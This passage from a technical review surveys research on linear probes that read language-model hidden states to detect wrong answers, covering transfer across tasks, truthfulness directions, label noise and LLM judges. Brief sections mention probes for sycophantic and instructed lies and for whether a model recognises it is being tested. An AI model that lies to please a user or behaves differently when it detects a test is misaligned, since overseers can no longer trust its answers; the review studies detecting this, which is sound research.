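A probe can also respond to a model keeping its answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained an accuracy probe on first answers to trivia questions, froze it, and applied it again after the user asked the model to answer once more. On questions that Qwen2.5 7B got wrong both times, the probe's estimate that the answer was right rose by an average of 0.38, while P(True) rose by only 0.01. The probe's estimate still rose by 0.32 on questions missing from its training data.

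This seems to be a third thing a probe can detect, separate from correctness and the model's verdict. When the user instead argued for a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.65 while P(True) stayed at about 0.86, so asking the model was more reliable than the probe in that case.

The finding is narrow, because Llama 3 8B showed a smaller rise on new questions and the effect did not replicate on the other four models Tran tested this way. A second answer in a conversation is also unlike anything in the probe's training data, so its hidden state may differ for reasons unrelated to how firmly the model holds the answer.

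### Confident errors

If a probe follows recall or endorsement, it will give its highest scores among wrong answers to the ones the model is surest about. How much this matters depends on the model. In Lu's sample, Qwen2.5 7B endorsed 1,719 of its 2,307 wrong maths answers, and Llama 3.1 8B endorsed 358 of 1,539. A probe that detected only the model's own judgement would miss about three quarters of Qwen's errors in this sample and less than a quarter of Llama's.

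Semantic entropy also struggles to detect errors that a model repeats every time, so adding it to a probe may not help much with them. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained reasoning models to state a probe's score as their own confidence. Neither the probe nor the trained models could detect answers that were consistently wrong.

Larger models probably make confident errors of this kind too. Wang and colleagues, who planted false surname patterns in small models, also tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3. The models' stated confidence and the agreement among ten answers were higher when the names in the question and the answer often appeared together in Wikipedia. The researchers couldn't probe these two models because they had only API access.

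Cheang and colleagues recommend adding an outside check, such as a fact-checking module or a search for supporting documents, and reporting detection scores separately for the two kinds of error. Reporting separate scores takes little extra work. When most errors in the test are guesses, a detector can have a high overall AUROC and still fail on associated errors.

### An experiment that could separate truth from endorsement

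The clearest test would use questions for which a model endorses both a right and a wrong answer. Its verdict is the same for both, so a probe can't use it to tell them apart. Lu's data include 1,656 such maths questions for Qwen2.5 7B. Researchers could match the two answers to each question on the model's probability of saying yes, train a probe on some of the pairs and test it on the rest. An AUROC well above 0.5 would be evidence of a signal for truth that is independent of endorsement. They could then apply the same probe to questions for which the model rejects both answers. Lu's data include 1,745 such film questions for Llama 3.1 8B.

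The probe would also need the usual comparisons with the answer's probability and with a text classifier because, for example, wrong answers to maths problems might contain long decimals more often than correct ones.

A failure would be harder to interpret, because a probe can't find the right answer in a model that never learned it. The best test questions would therefore be ones that the model gets right in one wording and confidently wrong in another. The model has the correct information in those cases, so if a probe still couldn't prefer the right answer, that would be good evidence that it detects only what the model is inclined to accept.

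## Whether a probe trained on one task works on another

People who use a language model will ask it questions unlike the ones in a probe's training data. How much the probe loses depends on what has changed:

- the questions are new but come from the same dataset, as in most of the scores quoted so far;
- the subject is new, as when a probe trained on statements about cities has to judge statements about companies;
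- the dataset is new but needs the same skill, as when a probe trained on quiz questions meets questions that people typed into Google;
- the skill is new, such as maths after trivia;
- the wording of the prompt is new, although the questions are the same.

Studies often change several of these together, which makes their results look more contradictory than they are. Changing only the subject has given mixed results. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier worked well on topics missing from its training data, while Seo and colleagues' probe did much worse on new subjects. Studies disagree most about whether probes transfer to new skills.

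### From one skill to another

Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. The datasets cover trivia, film roles, pronouns, common-sense reasoning, maths and the sentiment of film reviews. For each test dataset, they used the layer and token that worked best on that dataset, which slightly favours the transferred probes. On Mistral-7b-instruct, most of the scores were above 0.5, which seemed to support the idea that all the tasks share a signal of correctness.

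Their measure makes transfer look better than it would be in use. They report the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so a probe that ranks answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.3, counts as 0.7. This is reasonable for testing whether the probe's direction has any relation to correctness on the new task, but someone using the probe wouldn't know to reverse its scores.

They then subtracted the score of their best baseline, the lowest token score in the exact answer, and found that the transferred probes rarely beat it. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that need similar skills. Probes transferred among three fact-recall tasks (trivia, HotpotQA and film roles) and among three common-sense reasoning tasks. Transfer between trivia and maths worked better in one direction than in the other, and they could not explain why. They conclude that models have several signals of correctness,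 each tied to a skill.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found similar groups of tasks. They tested seven datasets on three small models, including Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, which all test general knowledge, but biology questions and maths problems fell outside this group.

To find out why, they compared the probes' weights. The cosine similarity between two probes was usually below 0.5, but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ. Pairs with more similar weights transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. They then trained sparse probes, replacing the usual penalty with $\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, so each probe uses only a small set of coordinates. The sparse probes worked as well as ordinary ones. The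 sets for TriviaQA and NQ overlapped by more than 30%, but most pairs overlapped by less than 15%.

These comparisons are weaker evidence of separate signals than they appear. When several coordinates carry the same information, a sparse probe may keep one of them almost arbitrarily, so two probes can detect the same signal using different coordinates. A cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 is also much larger than chance would produce, since two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional hidden states usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

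Their other experiments are more convincing. A probe trained on six of the datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The weighted sum of the other six datasets' probes that best fitted the seventh also did worse than the seventh's own probe. A more flexible detector, which sends each hidden state to some of 16 small neural networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

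### A detector that recognises the task

A probe can score well on a mixed dataset by telling its tasks apart if their error rates differ. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, using RAGTruth, a collection of responses that six models wrote from supplied documents and that people checked for errors. Its tasks are answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data. Llama 2 7B made errors in 86% of its business descriptions, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries.

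A rule that flags only business descriptions, and flags all of them, has an AUROC of 0.712. On the same responses, a semantic entropy probe scored 0.714 and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored 0.704. ReDeEP, a detector that compares a model's use of the document with its use of its own knowledge, scored 0.733 or 0.746, depending on the version. Within each task, one version of ReDeEP scored 0.636 on question answering, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions. A linear probe could identify the business-description task perfectly from the last token, so any detector that uses hidden states can easily learn to flag responses by task.

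Dubanowska and colleagues then moved five detectors from RAGTruth to SQuAD, where the model answers questions about Wikipedia passages. The detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55, which is close to chance. One of them, a logistic regression on hidden states, had scored 0.795 on RAGTruth as a whole. When trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another, it scored between 0.45 and 0.56.

The set-up may explain some of this failure. The probes used the layers that worked best on RAGTruth as a whole, where recognising the task helps most. With those layers, the logistic regression scored only 0.56 to 0.60 even on the task it was trained on, so its score had little room to fall on another task. The labelling also differed, since people marked the RAGTruth answers and Llama 3 70B marked the SQuAD ones. The result is good evidence that an overall score on a mixed dataset is a poor guide to performance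 on new data, but weaker evidence that no probe could have transferred.

### Two directions and their sum

Poor transfer between two tasks doesn't show that no single probe can work on both. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. Right and wrong trivia answers differ only in the first, and right and wrong maths answers only in the second. Three probes, with their weights in brackets, then give these scores:

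| Answer | Hidden state | Trivia probe (1, 0) | Maths probe (0, 1) | Combined probe (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, right | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trivia, wrong | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Maths, right | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Maths, wrong | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The trivia probe gives every maths answer a score of 0, so its AUROC on maths is 0.5, and the maths probe likewise has an AUROC of 0.5 on trivia. The combined probe, which is the sum of the two, ranks every right answer above every wrong one in both tasks. Azizian and colleagues found much the same thing in real hidden states. A probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as one made by adding the weights of the seven separate probes, and both were only slightly worse than each separate probe on its own dataset.

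But the combined probe in the example adds two unrelated signals and contains no general signal of correctness. If right and wrong answers to coding questions differed only in a third coordinate, the probe would give all of them a score of 0. So a probe that works on every task it was trained on could be detecting a general signal or several narrow ones. The only way to tell which is to test it on a task that wasn't in its training data.

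### Training on many tasks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran this test with far more tasks in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. A hyperplane is the flat boundary a linear probe draws between right and wrong answers. The team first trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone, using Llama 2 7B Chat. It was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing would get about 50%.

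They then trained on up to 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight datasets, which cover short factual answers, summaries and sentence completion. They added training data in stages, which separates the effect of a new task from that of a new dataset. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | Other tasks only | Plus other datasets from the same task | Plus the test dataset itself |
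|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 69.2% | 71.4% | 79.1% |
| Difference between averages | 70.5% | 69.5% | 71.6% |
| Asking the model | 64.8% | 66.1% | 68.7% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 77.7% | 76.1% | 85.2% |

Training a probe on many tasks raised its accuracy on unseen tasks from 54% to about 70%. Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of the data mattered far more than the number of examples. On Mistral 7B, the better probe reached 77% on unseen tasks. This is the best evidence that part of the signal is shared across tasks.

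The probes seem to learn only a modest amount that carries over to other tasks, though. On unseen tasks, the two Llama 2 probes beat asking the model directly by only 4.4 and 5.7 points. Logistic regression gained about eight more points when its training data included the test dataset, but only two when it included other datasets from the same task, so it still learned a lot that was specific to each dataset.

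Another problem is that most of the wrong answers were not the model's own. Liu and colleagues picked wrong options from multiple-choice questions, swapped details, or had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write convincing false answers. If GPT's false answers differ in style from the reference answers, a probe could learn that difference on one dataset and use it on another. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a study of why models give wrong answers to questions they can answer, found that probes detected a model's own mistakes less well after training on data that wasn't specific to that model. The source of the wrong answers might also explain why Azizian and colleagues, who used answers the models had generated, found so little transfer from six tasks to a seventh, though they also had far fewer training tasks.

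### A spectrum of directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that hidden states contain both general and narrow directions, and some that work for several kinds of truth but not others. Their main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and five kinds of true and false statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. They also tested two kinds of lying. In one, the model changes its answer to a science or maths question to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. In the other, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as a lie because it goes against what the user asked for.

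Probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. Those trained on one of the five kinds of statement also worked well on the other four and on some earlier tests of deception, but scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. The probe trained on the pretend-dishonest data did worst, scoring about 0.28 on the ordinary statements.

The labels may explain much of that low score. In the pretend-dishonest data, false statements count as honest, so the labels are the reverse of literal truth. A probe that learned to detect literal truth from them would have its sign reversed, and would rank ordinary false statements above true ones. By the measure Orgad and colleagues used, 0.28 would count as 0.72.

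When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains, it did about as well on each domain as the best separate probe. They take this as proof that general directions exist and that training on one domain usually fails to find them. But the training data included every domain in the test, so the combined probe in the earlier example would also do well. They themselves suggest that the general directions may be sums of narrower ones.

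They also looked for general directions one at a time. They trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another on what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions all worked well across domains, and the first had an accuracy between 85% and 100% on each. They also found directions specific to one domain. After removing the shared directions, they could still train accurate probes for a single domain, but these were near chance on the others.

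The narrow directions were better than the general one at steering the model toward right answers. The researchers added each direction to the computation of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the probabilities the model gave to a right and a wrong answer to a factual question. Most narrow directions increased the ratio of right to wrong, by about 5% on average, while the general direction reduced it by about 7%. Both effects are small, and the test covered only factual recall, where a direction that also reflects flattery of the user may do harm. Still, the results provide no evidence that the model uses a general direction to tell the truth.

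### Why similar probes can look different

Ying and colleagues also found a better way to compare two probes than ordinary cosine similarity. For probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, they compute

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data, which records how much each coordinate varies and which ones vary together. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, as if the probes were nearly opposite. But the second coordinate barely varies, so it hardly affects either probe's scores. The adjusted cosine is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09), or about 0.83.

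Across pairs of domains, the adjusted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This isn't very surprising, because the adjusted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores closely follow those of a nearly perfect probe will also do well. The adjusted cosine can't predict transfer to a task without labels, since computing it requires a probe trained on that task. Its main use here is to show that the low ordinary cosines in Azizian and colleagues' study may overstate how different their probes were, though this doesn't affect their direct tests of transfer.

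### Changing only the prompt

Simhi and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts under a plain prompt, then asked the same questions under four other kinds of prompt. One urged the model to be accurate, and another imitated a hesitant user. A third described a student called Bob who only needed to pass a test, and contained deliberate typing errors. The last resembled the instructions that real users and developers write. Some answers became wrong. For example, Mistral 7B correctly put the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean under the plain prompt, but put it in the Pacific when told to be factual.

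For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, linear probes trained under one kind of prompt lost less than five points when tested under the others. The sets of wrong answers for any two prompts overlapped by only 29% to 47%, so the probes had learned more than a list of questions that the model gets wrong. Some of the transfer could still come from familiar questions, if a question in one prompt's training set appeared in another prompt's test set.

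Noël (2026), *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, seems at first to contradict this. Noël studied directions that are supposed to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. To find one, researchers average the hidden states for prompts that announce a test, then subtract the average for prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and combined them into 36 pairs, always with the same task text. Two directions from the same pair, computed on different halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs.

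The correlation between model size and the probe's score across four Qwen2.5 models also depended on the wording of the pair, ranging from −0.99 to 0.94. Adding tasks would not fix this, because one task was enough to recover a pair's direction almost exactly.

Noël points out that researchers build truthfulness directions in the same way. The warning applies most directly when the two classes come from different instructions, such as "be honest" and "tell a lie", because the difference in wording becomes part of the direction. A probe trained on right and wrong answers to the same prompt mostly avoids this, since the shared wording largely cancels out. That may be why the probes in Simhi and colleagues' study transferred so well. A cosine of 0.37 also doesn't reliably predict how well a direction would work under another prompt, for the reasons given above.

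### What to test before relying on a probe

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing any detector with a simple rule based on features of the dataset and with a plain linear probe, and testing it on a dataset that nobody used to train or tune it. The other results suggest some further checks:

- Leave out whole datasets and whole skills when testing, as well as individual questions.
- Report the AUROC for each task separately, without reversing scores that fall below 0.5.
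- On each new task, compare the probe with the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
- Try several prompts, including the one the finished system will use.
- Repeat the tests when the model changes. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary statements detected flattering lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B but only 0.62 in the chat version.

The most useful check is to label some answers from real use. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is enough to show that the probe does better than chance but not to distinguish 0.75 from 0.70. The labeled answers could also be used to train the probe later, since a few examples from a new source seem to help more than many from an old one. When nobody can label such answers, an entropy probe may be safer, because Kossen and colleagues found that such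 probes transfer better.

Choosing a cautious threshold is a poor substitute for these tests. Azizian and colleagues tried to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on a task that was not in the training data. They compared the probe's default threshold with two kinds of conformal prediction, which sets the threshold using labelled answers from known tasks. The second kind allows for differences between tasks.

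| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal prediction for many tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Ordinary conformal prediction met the target on average, but in the worst fifth of cases it accepted 47% or more of the wrong answers. Its guarantee holds only when the new answers resemble those used to set the threshold. The version for many tasks was safer but rejected about three quarters of the right answers. Changing the threshold does not improve how well a probe ranks the answers.

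### What would settle whether a general direction exists

A convincing test would train a probe on many skills and test it on one that is missing entirely, using answers the model wrote itself. One way to score it is to compare three results on the missing skill: the AUROC $A_{\text{others}}$ of the probe trained on the other skills, $A_{\text{own}}$ of a probe trained on the missing skill itself, and $A_{\text{output}}$ of the best score based on the model's output. The share of the probe's advantage that transfers is then

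$$s = \frac{A_{\text{others}} - A_{\text{output}}}{A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{output}}}$$

If a probe reaches 0.80 when trained on another task and 0.90 when trained on the same task, and the output score reaches 0.75, a third of the probe's advantage over the output score transfers. Liu and colleagues' accuracies for Llama 2, with asking the model as the output score, give (69.2 − 64.8)/(79.1 − 64.8), or about 31%.

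Repeating this with 5, 10, 20 and 40 training skills would show how the share changes as skills are added. If hidden states contain a strong general direction, the share should rise towards 1 as the narrow signals average out. If a combined probe only adds up narrow signals, the share should stay near zero for any skill unlike the ones in training. A share that levels off partway would fit the spectrum that Ying and colleagues propose. The experiment should include at least one large model, because Azizian and colleagues used models with at most about eight billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues found better transfer in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 than in the seven-billion-parameter version.

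Even a share close to 1 would not show what the general direction represents. Lu found that a direction for the model's own verdict transferred between maths and film questions, but a direction for correctness did not. The missing skill should therefore include many wrong answers that the model endorses, and the probe should rank them below right answers that the model rejects.

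## Where the training labels come from and what their errors do

All the scores so far depend on the answers being correctly marked right or wrong. A probe learns from these labels, and researchers usually score it against labels from the same source. Labelling mistakes can therefore make a good probe look bad or a useless one look good.

### Eight sources of labels

| Source | Cost | Suits | Typical error |
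|---|---|---|---|
| String match (the reply contains the reference answer) | Almost nothing | Short answers with one correct form | Rejects synonyms; accepts replies that mention the answer only to reject it |
| Word overlap with the reference, above a cut-off | Almost nothing | Questions with a reference answer | Rejects right answers in other words; accepts wrong ones that copy the reference's phrasing |
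| LLM judge | One or two model calls per answer | Almost any text | Applies a different standard from the one intended; lacks the relevant facts |
| Human annotators | Highest | Anything a person can check | Overlooks errors in long texts; annotators disagree |
| Unit tests | Cheap to run, costly to write | Code | Pass programs with bugs the tests don't cover |
| Constructed true and false statements | Almost nothing | Facts from tables | False statements differ from a model's own mistakes |
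| Share of sampled answers that are right | Many graded answers per question | Question-only probes | Sampling noise, plus the grader's errors |
| Another detector, such as semantic entropy | Extra answers, but no answer key | Questions nobody has answered | Copies the detector's blind spots |

String matching fails most often when the answer key is incomplete, as with Daniel Bernoulli's fields of work. Word overlap is meant to be more forgiving, but it can give a wrong answer a much higher score than a right one. The usual measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. If that series has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$, the score is $2L/(m+n)$. If the reference is "Hartford" and the model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", the score is 2/7, or 0.29. If the reference is that whole sentence and the model writes "The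 capital of Connecticut is New Haven", the score is 10/13, or 0.77.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists several published detector tests that used ROUGE-L cut-offs of 0.3 or 0.5. On the paper's own data, the best cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07, because the models wrote full sentences and the references were short. The paper also cites two 2025 re-evaluations, by Janiak and colleagues and by Kulkarni and colleagues, as evidence that automatic scores can overstate progress or rank methods in the wrong order.

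Human labels also contain errors. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) had 18 trained people check answers against supplied documents, some as long as 94,000 characters. A single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time, so the researchers collected up to six votes on each answer.

The same study shows that constructed errors are a poor substitute for real ones. A version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned to detect errors reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.996 on a dataset whose wrong answers GPT-3.5 had written on request. It scored 0.67 and 0.66 on two datasets of errors that models had made on their own.

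The share of sampled answers that are correct is noisy when there are few samples. For a question that a model gets right two times in three, the share has a standard error of about 0.09 with 30 answers and about 0.21 with five. Grading mistakes pull the share towards one half. If the grader is wrong 10% of the time, a question that the model always gets right appears to have a success rate of 0.9.

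### Random mistakes

Suppose half the answers in a test are right, and a random share $e$ of the labels are flipped. Take one answer labelled right and one labelled wrong. With probability $(1-e)^2$, both labels are correct, and the probe ranks the pair as the labels do with probability $A$, its true AUROC. With probability $e^2$, both labels are wrong, and it does so with probability $1-A$. Otherwise the two answers are both right or both wrong, and the chance is one half. Adding these up gives

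$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1-2e)(A - 0.5)$$

If 10% of labels are flipped, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 has a measured AUROC of 0.82. A perfect probe has a measured AUROC of $1-e$, where $e$ is the fraction of labels flipped, or 0.90 in this case. A probe that scores above $1-e$, beyond sampling error, must be predicting some of the labelling mistakes.

Random label flips in the training data do less harm. If a probe uses the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers, flipping a share $e$ of the labels multiplies that difference by $1-2e$, which shortens the vector but leaves its direction unchanged. The probe then needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many examples to estimate the direction equally well, or 1.6 times as many for 10% noise and twice as many for 15%.

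Chen and colleagues tested how label errors affect their detector by corrupting 15% of its training labels. Its F1 fell from 0.663 to 0.631 with random flips, and to 0.632 and 0.638 when the corrupted labels came from annotators who had disagreed with the final label. With labels from an LLM judge that was right 75% of the time, F1 was 0.643. The losses are modest, and realistic errors did no more damage than random ones, although Chen and colleagues claim in their introduction that they did. The detector was a fine-tuned model that read the text, so the losses might be larger or smaller for a small probe on hidden states.

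### Systematic mistakes

Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because a probe can learn the pattern. Suppose a test has 100 right and 100 wrong answers, half of each short and half long, and the labeller marks every long right answer wrong. These are the AUROCs that three probes would get:

| Probe detects | With these labels | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is right | 0.83 | 1.00 |
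| Whether the answer is short | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is both right and short | 1.00 | 0.75 |

When probes are evaluated against the faulty labels, a perfect probe scores the same as a useless one, and a probe that has learned the labeller's mistake scores higher than both. Collecting more labels from the same source doesn't fix this, and neither does testing on held-out questions, because their labels contain the same mistake.

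This happened when Chen and colleagues scored detectors against different test labels. One detector was an LLM judge with three worked examples in its prompt, and the same model without the examples supplied the noisy labels.

| Test labels | Accuracy of a perfect detector | Judge with examples: accuracy | Judge with examples: F1 | Fine-tuned detector: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100% | 73.8% | 0.692 | 0.663 |
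| Human, 15% flipped at random | 85% | 65.6% | 0.613 | 0.620 |
| LLM judge | 75% | 93.0% | 0.929 | 0.708 |

The detector's accuracy against the judge's labels was 93%, far above the 75% that a perfect detector would get, because it was mostly agreeing with its own labels. The fine-tuned detector also improved when scored against the judge's labels, even though it had learned from human labels, so the judge's mistakes probably have something in common with those of other models.

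Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, trained probes on Llama 2 7B with labels from Mistral 7B. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.858 on 5,000 held-out answers. But Mistral appears to have labelled those answers too, and nobody checked a sample by hand. The score therefore measures how well the probe predicts Mistral's verdicts and is weak evidence of how well it detects errors.

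### Judges that penalise extra detail

An LLM judge's errors depend heavily on its instructions. Suppose the reference answer is "Hartford" and a model answers "Hartford, which lies on the Connecticut River". The extra detail is true but isn't in the reference. A judge told to check whether the reference supports everything in the answer will mark it wrong, while a judge told to look for false claims will mark it right. Valjakka and colleagues call the first standard reference faithfulness and the second factual correctness.

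To measure how often labels follow the wrong standard, they had Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each answer the same 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. One person, who could look things up, marked an answer wrong if it contradicted the reference or made a specific false claim. A second person independently labelled 300 of the 900 answers. Cohen's kappa between the two was 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

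The table compares automatic labels with those of the first person, who marked 499 answers right and 401 wrong. BERTScore compares texts by the similarity of their word vectors, and the entailment model checks whether the reference implies the answer. The cut-offs for ROUGE-L and BERTScore come from cross-validation on the human labels.

| Label source | Right answers marked wrong | Wrong answers marked right | Share of labels wrong |
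|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 381 | 4 | 43% |
| GPT-5.4, correctness prompt | 76 | 47 | 14% |
| GPT-5 mini, faithfulness prompt | 255 | 15 | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, correctness prompt | 58 | 66 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 84 | 43 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness prompt | 54 | 58 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, faithfulness prompt | 278 | 48 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, correctness prompt | 95 | 122 | 24% |
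| ROUGE-L | 63 | 195 | 29% |
| BERTScore | 146 | 123 | 30% |
| Entailment model | 468 | 6 | 53% |

A capable judge can still apply the wrong standard. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected three quarters of the right answers, including 144 of Mistral's 147, while Claude Opus 4.7 was hardly affected. Smaller judges had other problems. Llama 3 8B, which judged some of its own answers, accepted 260 of the 401 wrong answers under the correctness prompt.

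Two further experiments support the researchers' explanation. When they removed the extra details from answers, the share of correct answers that the faithfulness prompt rejected fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. For GPT-5 mini, they also separately varied the standard and the amount of structure in the prompt. Changing the standard improved agreement with people, but adding structure made no detectable difference.

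This creates the same problem for a probe as the long-answer example. Labels from a faithfulness prompt would teach the probe to flag detail, and hidden states almost certainly encode how much detail an answer contains. The faithfulness standard suits tasks where a model has to keep to a supplied document. The study is limited because it treated one person's labels as the truth and took all its answers from three fairly small models.

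### Checking a judge against people

Fujikawa and Sato used GPT-5 mini to label the answers for their max-pooling detector, and compared GPT-5 mini's labels with the human labels in TruthfulQA. The two sets of labels matched on 95.3% of 1,853 answers. GPT-5 mini marked only 4 of 873 wrong answers as correct, but it marked 83 of 980 correct answers as wrong, typically because they were hedged or incomplete.

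The 95.3% agreement is slightly inflated. The researchers began with 2,000 answers and dropped 147 that the judge had first called wrong and then, on a second look, called right. If the first verdict was wrong on all of these, agreement on the full set would have been 88%. The check also provides little evidence about the labels for their long answers, which had no references.

They filtered the answers in the main experiments in the same way. This removed about 3% of the answers to trivia questions but 18% to 25% of the answers to SQuAD questions, which were asked without their passages. The dropped answers are probably the hardest to classify, and a deployed detector would have to score them too.

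### When the answer's appearance gives it away

Villuri and colleagues tested how much labels matter when models write their own conclusions to logical arguments instead of judging prepared ones. They compared probes with a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness. When they first labelled answers by whether they contained the right keywords, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.870 on new data and the probes had 0.856.

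Two LLM judges then relabelled the answers and agreed with each other at least 99% of the time. Under their stricter standard, the share of right answers fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. On the four-billion-parameter model, the visible features now scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818, compared with 0.970 and 0.837 under a more lenient standard. Combining the visible features with the hidden states didn't help.

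The keyword labels had made the probes look competitive because whether an answer contains certain words depends partly on its length and form, which hidden states also encode. Under the better labels, the models' failures often turned out to be fragments or half a conclusion, which anyone can see without reading activations. For predictions made before the answer began, four facts about the problem, including its number of premises and the length of the prompt, also predicted correctness better than every probe.

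This result is more a reason for caution about one kind of task than evidence against probes in general. Wrong trivia answers usually look just like right ones, so a baseline that uses ten features of an answer's form would probably do much worse on trivia. The adjudicators were also language models, and two models can agree because they make the same mistake. But the baseline takes very little compute, and few of the studies described here include one like it.

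### Refusals

A refusal is neither right nor wrong, and researchers label it differently. Orgad and colleagues exclude refusals, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues count them as wrong. Salehmohamed and colleagues count a refusal as right when the supplied passage doesn't contain the answer, and one of their labelling rules checks for phrases such as "cannot determine".

Whether researchers count refusals as wrong or exclude them can change a probe's AUROC a lot. Suppose a model gets 500 questions right and 300 wrong, and refuses 200. A probe that detects every refusal but gives all attempted answers the same score has an AUROC of 0.70 if refusals count as wrong and 0.50 if they are excluded. Kazei found refusals much easier to predict than errors, so counting refusals as wrong probably inflates many scores.

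If a model refuses the hardest questions, excluding refusals leaves an easier set, which makes models with different refusal rates hard to compare. The safest approach is to label refusals separately, compute the AUROC on attempted answers, and report the refusal rate beside it. Phrase lists used to detect refusals need checking by hand, because they can mislabel an attempt such as "I'm not certain, but I think it's Hartford" as a refusal.

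### Partly right answers

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Connecticut and answers "Hartford, founded in 1950", which gets the capital right and the date wrong. Valjakka and colleagues label this answer wrong because they count any specific false claim as an error. Orgad and colleagues check only the exact answer, "Hartford", so they would label it correct. Both standards are reasonable, but a probe trained under one will look worse when evaluated under the other.

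A single label for a whole answer is less informative about its parts when the answer is long. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of containing an error, a 20-sentence answer has a 64% chance of containing at least one. This is why the studies of uncertainty heads and invented entities label claims or names separately.

Labels for long answers can also be unstable. When Fujikawa and Sato changed their prompts to request a specific length and structure, the share of answers labelled wrong fell from 83.6% to 12.3% for one model and from 72.8% to 14.8% for another. The new prompts may have made the answers more accurate, but a drop this large suggests the judge's labels also depend on the form of the answer.

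### When errors are rare

The noise formula changes when most answers are right. If a share $\alpha$ of the answers labelled wrong are really right, and a share $\beta$ of those labelled right are really wrong, then

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1-\alpha-\beta)(A-0.5)$$

as long as the mistakes are random within each class. Suppose a strong model gives 5,000 right answers and 400 wrong ones, roughly the ratio for Llama 3.3 70B on trivia. A judge with the error rates that GPT-5 mini showed on TruthfulQA would reject about 425 of the right answers and catch about 398 of the wrong ones. More than half of the "wrong" answers would be right. Although 92% of the labels are correct, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 would measure 0.69. Judges may do better on trivia, where the references are clearer, but small error rates matter more as models improve.

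When errors are rare, a probe also has few examples of them to learn from. Salehmohamed and colleagues therefore give wrong answers more weight in training, in proportion to how rare they are. This helps the probe learn from errors but distorts its probabilities. If one answer in ten is wrong and each wrong answer counts nine times, an answer with a 10% chance of being wrong gets an error score of 0.5. The scores then need recalibrating on data with the real share of errors.

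### What a sound protocol contains

The results above suggest these steps:

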